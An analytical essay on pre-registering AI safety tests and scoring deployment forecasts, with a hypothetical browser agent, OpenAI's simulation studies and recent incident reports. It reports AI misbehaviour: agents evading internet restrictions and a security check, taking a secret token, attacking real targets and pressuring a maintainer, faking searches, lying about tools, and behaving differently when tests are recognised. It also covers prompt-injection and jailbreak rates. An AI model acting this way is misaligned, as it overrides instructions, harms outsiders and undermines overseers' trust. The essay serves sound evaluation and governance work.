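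Outsiders can also review the reports without testing a model. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula did this in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It compared the card with four of Anthropic's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were. A registered plan would make such reviews much easier, because reviewers could check the report against it to see what was missing.

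### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring both reforms, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider that chose its threshold after seeing the results would break that rule, but outsiders would have trouble proving it because the provider doesn't have to publish the threshold or deposit it with anyone beforehand.

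These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. An agent that does people's shopping probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

The act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, and they send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The framework fixes some of the standards before a given test, and the AI Office can compare the report with it, though the public may see only summaries.

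California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether their mitigations are adequate. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. This requirement resembles the rule for amending a registered plan, except that developers can change the framework after seeing a test result.

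New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

None of these rules appears to require a developer to register the plan for a particular test, or to make residual harm the main result. They also mostly concern much larger harms than the browser agent is likely to cause. Twenty leaked inboxes a month would be far less serious than a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

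A regulator could close much of the gap without creating a new kind of institution. Developers that already have to send a framework to the AI Office could also send their test plan before the test begins. Large customers might require this sooner, since they can put a condition in a contract without waiting for a legislature.

### Thresholds in companies' own frameworks

Developers also set rules for themselves. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework to meet both the California law and the EU code. The Fable 5.1 card shows how much discretion such a framework can leave the developer after it has seen the test results.

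The framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the second if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs over time. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on two simulated campaigns. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier.

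Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between capable models, and Claude simulated the campaign's targets, so nobody knows whether real people would have believed it. Both reasons are good, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets weren't human. A registered plan could have made clear to readers from the start that a low score would rule out the second tier but a high score wouldn't show that the model had reached it. The fully trained models refused these tasks, so the dispute is about the model's abilities, not what customers could get it to do.

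Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the newer model's biology tests. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's second biology threshold, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may be well justified, and because the company lists them, readers can at least look for the reasons.

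OpenAI describes an alignment test that can block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, but outsiders also need to know which result blocks a model. The decision might depend on a number set before the test or on managers' judgement after they read the results. The difference would matter a great deal for a model that narrowly passed.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) discusses a later release, for which OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and notes that the change only partly solved the problem. If OpenAI had published a limit beforehand, readers could have seen whether the partial fix met it.

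### Whether publishing weaknesses helps attackers

A report on what gets through a safeguard might help people who are trying to get through it, and developers take this risk seriously. In its instructions to a Claude model reviewing part of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic said it preferred not to publish competitively sensitive information, details that might draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims it couldn't support. It also published its August risk report in redacted form.

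Most of what a registered report needs wouldn't help an attacker much. If the browser company publishes a rate of 16 in 1,000, with the number of scenarios and the upper bound, criminals learn only that attacks sometimes work, which they probably assumed already. The text of a successful attack would help them more, but the company can keep it secret and publish its hash instead.

The difficult cases lie in between. Anthropic's discussion of fallbacks is among the most useful parts of its card, but attackers can also learn from it that injections succeed more often when an older model takes over. They might then set off the classifier on purpose to cause a fallback. Anthropic published the finding while it was still working on the problem, presumably because auto mode and the probes stop most of these attacks. Otherwise, it would have made sense to wait until the problem was fixed.

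Software companies have long dealt with this by giving themselves time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. The browser company could also hold back the details, up to a fixed limit of perhaps 90 days, as long as it publishes the overall rate at once. Without the limit, it could delay an embarrassing result indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed. An outside evaluator should see the full version from the start.

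The report should also give the reason for each omission. Of Anthropic's three reasons, only the second is about safety. California already lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

### Whether candid developers are punished

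Anthropic published the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and VentureBeat put the 31 percent figure in a headline about hijacked browser agents. Google had published no rate for Gemini 3, so nobody could write a similar headline about Google. If reporting failures brings companies this kind of coverage, others will be tempted to disclose as little as they can.

But VentureBeat had also praised Anthropic for publishing numbers that security managers could use when deciding what to buy. Two articles from one outlet can't show whether candour wins or loses a company customers. The incentive is still a problem, because a cautious executive will expect a bad headline and may not count on praise.

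Anthropic has continued to publish unflattering results about its own models. Its card for Fable 5.1 shows that the model did worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against the older coding attacker. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious agent requests less often than any other model in the comparison. But these comparisons are with other Claude models, so the company risked less than if it had reported losing to a competitor.

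A shared test would reduce the penalty for candour, because every company's model would face the same attacks. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 percent of cases, compared with 9.2 percent for the strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others. The candid company looks good in this comparison, although the conditions weren't identical. Anthropic says the Claude models ran without safeguards designed for prompt injection, and understands that the other companies' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with such safeguards. Those safeguards, if present, would have favoured the rivals.

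The comparison still depends on companies agreeing to publish it, and they are more likely to agree when they expect to do well. A law requiring every large developer to report the same figures would solve that. Until then, a business choosing a browser agent can ask each supplier for the attack success rate with safeguards on, per attempt and per scenario, and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

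## Checking the registered forecast after release

The browser company reports 16 serious harms per 1,000 attack runs for filter version 2.4. After release, that rate becomes a forecast: if attackers reach about 1,000 customer sessions a month and are about as good as the testers, about 16 of those sessions will end in a serious harm. The company can register this forecast too, along with a method for counting what happens, and then check whether it was right.

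### Counting and scoring

Suppose 40 attacks succeed after release. The filter may be weaker against real attackers than against the testers, or attackers may have reached 2,500 sessions instead of the forecast 1,000. The company should therefore register separate forecasts for the number of attacks and the success rate, and score each one.

Customers run 10 million sessions a month, so a random sample of 100,000 would include about ten attacked sessions and probably no serious harm. Complaints would miss any harm that customers never notice. A better method is to have an automated judge scan every session and have people read whatever it flags. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless session in 10,000, people would read about 1,000 false alarms a month to find 16 real harms, which is manageable. They would also need to read some unflagged sessions, as in the test before release.

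The simplest score is the multiplicative error, the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5, the actual rate is either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4

OpenAI's researchers have tried this on a large scale with a chatbot, using a method called Deployment Simulation. They take real conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for known kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way.

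*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

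For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before they looked at real usage. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. That figure includes retrospective forecasts for earlier models, but the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give about the same median. The table shows the five largest errors for GPT-5.4 and two of the best forecasts, in bad answers per 100,000.

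| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 times |
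| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 times |

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods, one of which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. That guess was also off by a median factor of about 1.5, and the registered test found no evidence that the simulation beat it. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. For example, it correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. Large changes like this matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

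The simulation was also compared with OpenAI's usual test, which replays conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The usual test covers only nine kinds of harmful content, and the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer than the usual test's for six of them. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, against 16 for the usual test. Among the 13 cases with large changes, the simulation was right in 12 and the usual test in 7.

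### What a good median hides

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search the web. The researchers forecast that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. If the other 19 forecasts had been perfect, the median error would have been 1, meaning no error, however large this miss was.

Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but the same thing could happen with a severe harm. Suppose the browser company forecasts 500 misplaced clicks, 40 unwanted purchases and 1 leaked inbox in a month, then counts 450, 50 and 20. Its median error is a factor of 1.25, which looks excellent, but it underestimated the worst harm by a factor of 20. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were also all underestimates.

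For their registered tests, the researchers used a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If *p* is the forecast rate, *N* the number of answers and *K* the number of bad ones, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

A lower score means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. Its advantage is that forecasters do best on average by giving the rate they really expect. But when researchers average the score over many behaviours, the common ones affect the average most. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 worsened the score more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21, because fabricated facts were about nine times as common. The browser company should therefore score each severity level separately and publish its largest error beside the median.

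OpenAI doesn't expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. At the browser company, a failure that rare would still happen about once a month.

The researchers also looked for the cause of their errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come mainly from the replay. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the replay ran on different software from the real product, which they have since fixed. A new registered forecast would show how much the fix helped.

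### Who could verify the lock

The researchers registered their first forecasts with the Open Science Framework on 6 March 2026. They write that this was before GPT-5.4's release, but their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies a release date of 5 March. Time zones might explain the discrepancy, and the registration came before the measured conversations either way.

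On 20 April, after improving the simulation, the team registered new forecasts. The conversations used for scoring were already more than three weeks old, but the team says none of its members looked at the results until the next day. They later found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, which is some evidence of good faith.

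The table shows the p-value at each stage, which is how often chance alone would favour the simulation at least this much.

| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against OpenAI's usual test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Without the registration, readers might have seen only the middle row, or only its second figure.

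Outsiders can check the dates and contents of the registrations, but not whether anyone looked at the results early. They also can't recalculate the actual rates, because the conversations are private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) provides one independent point of comparison because it published some of the first forecasts at release. It forecast harassment in about 47 of every 100,000 answers and said the real rate should be lower, because other safeguards would catch some of them. The improved simulation revised the forecast to 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4, so the revised forecast for harassment was less accurate than the original.

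### Letting an outsider set the questions

A regulator could test a developer's predictions without its private data. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 post by Chan for the research group GovAI, describes how this might work. The developer submits its own test results. The regulator then writes a more varied set of tests and describes them to the developer. Without running the model, the developer must predict whether it will succeed at each task. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

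Underestimating a dangerous ability could harm society more than overestimating it, so a regulator scoring the predictions might penalise underestimates more heavily. But developers could then avoid penalties by always predicting the worst. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the trouble, because a regulator could just run more tests, and perhaps nobody can predict the results well. But it would take the browser company almost no effort. Before the outside firm ran the first 1,000 scenarios, the company could have written down how many serious harms it expected. If it had expected 5 and the firm found 41, the company would have had good reason to distrust its other assumptions about the filter.

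### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can also replay public conversations. OpenAI's researchers had three models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot queries. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right 63.9 percent of the time.

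This is better than might be expected from conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. The replay still brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use.

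Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average forecast error for deception and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became much less accurate.

The public data are much less useful for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. To forecast the browser agent's behaviour, an outsider would need a public collection of browsing sessions. Those sessions could include customers' e-mail, which few customers would want to publish.

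### Extending the method to coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A session can involve hundreds of actions, and each may depend on files or websites that have since changed. If an unreleased agent repeated those actions on live systems, it could also cause the harm the researchers were trying to forecast.

OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. In a first study of about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, the researchers gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model was then asked to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra help, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6 percent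 of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last turn of every task, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret token without permission and used it to read Slack messages.

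Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. The card gives no interval for this reduction, but if the flags were independent, the true reduction could be from about 30 to 70 percent. Sol was also easy to improve on, since OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Astra's absolute rate, about 63 per 100,000 tasks, is closer to a forecast of residual harm. But OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company. The card shows how two simulations differ but doesn't compare the results with what Astra did after release, so readers can't tell whether either simulation was accurate.

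### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI's researchers measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read finished sessions and say which were tests. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about how it might be graded or monitored.

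| Setting | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

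The first column shows how easy the tests are to recognise, but the model may not have noticed it was being tested while it was working. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. By all three measures, simulated use was much closer to real use than ordinary alignment tests were.

The advantage was smaller with coding agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. In separate tests by Apollo Research, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

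Registration doesn't remove this bias. The browser company could follow its plan exactly and still measure how the agent behaves when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent recognises half the attack runs as tests and never causes harm in those. The measured rate of 16 per 1,000 would then correspond to 32 per 1,000 among real customers, above the company's limit of 30.

The bias could also run the other way, because an agent that thinks nothing is real may take more risks. The company should therefore register a measure of evaluation awareness and report the harm rate separately for runs in which the agent seemed to suspect a test. When OpenAI did something similar, keeping only the Codex tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra's reduction in level-3 flags was 57 percent instead of 53. The similar result is mildly reassuring, but this check misses suspicions that a model doesn't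 write down, and OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than earlier models did.

### Harms that no plan named

The browser company's judge checks only outgoing mail, orders and payments, so it would record a safe run even if the agent posted a customer's tax return on a public forum.

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026 with an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's tests before deployment had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way past its internet restrictions and then published them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier. In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each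 looked acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

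The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with the replayed incidents in mind. Its severity grades are also open to question. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI might have given the command a higher grade if it had graded by potential harm.

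The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of the institute's own cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

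The exercise was meant to measure whether agents could solve a security challenge, and a score for that would not have shown this behaviour. Three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. The team stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert readers.

The figure of 10 runs in 122 isn't a forecast for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. AISI also isn't sure how far the agents believed their targets were real. The runs weren't independent either, because some agents found and used accounts that another agent had left behind.

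Once testers have seen a harm, they can name it in the next plan. AISI built a simulation of the same kind of attack and ran it on Astra before release. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

### Reserving a place for unforeseen harms

A plan can't list harms that nobody has thought of, but it can specify how testers will look for them and what will happen if they find one. The browser company might add these lines:

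| Item | Entry in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Transcript review | Two people read 200 randomly chosen runs in full, including runs that the judge scored as safe, and every run that an automated scan marks as unusual |
| Open category | Any other harm at severity level two or above; an outside evaluator decides what belongs here, without knowing the filter version |
| Incident log | For each event, the date, the software version, the harm, who found it and how long that took; the evaluator receives a copy within three days |
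| Reopening rule | Review the release if serious harms exceed 30 in a month; suspend the agent after one irreversible harm of a kind the plan did not name |

The company should report open-category harms alongside the primary outcome instead of adding them to it. Otherwise, the total would depend on how hard the reviewers had looked, and nobody could compare it with the registered forecast. These harms can still stop a release, because the reopening rule doesn't depend on the primary outcome alone.

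OpenAI's researchers registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers, and their audit found none. The threshold assumes that the audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A type occurring at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The evidence for the assumption is thin because it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit detected in retrospect.

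Waiting for ten cases is reasonable when the harm is a faked web search. For an irreversible harm, the company should act on the first confirmed case, as its reopening rule requires. This means it will sometimes suspend the agent over a freak accident, and customers will lose a few days of service during the investigation. To limit the disruption, the rule could let the company restore service once the evaluator agrees that the cause is understood and that the repair has passed a test on new scenarios.
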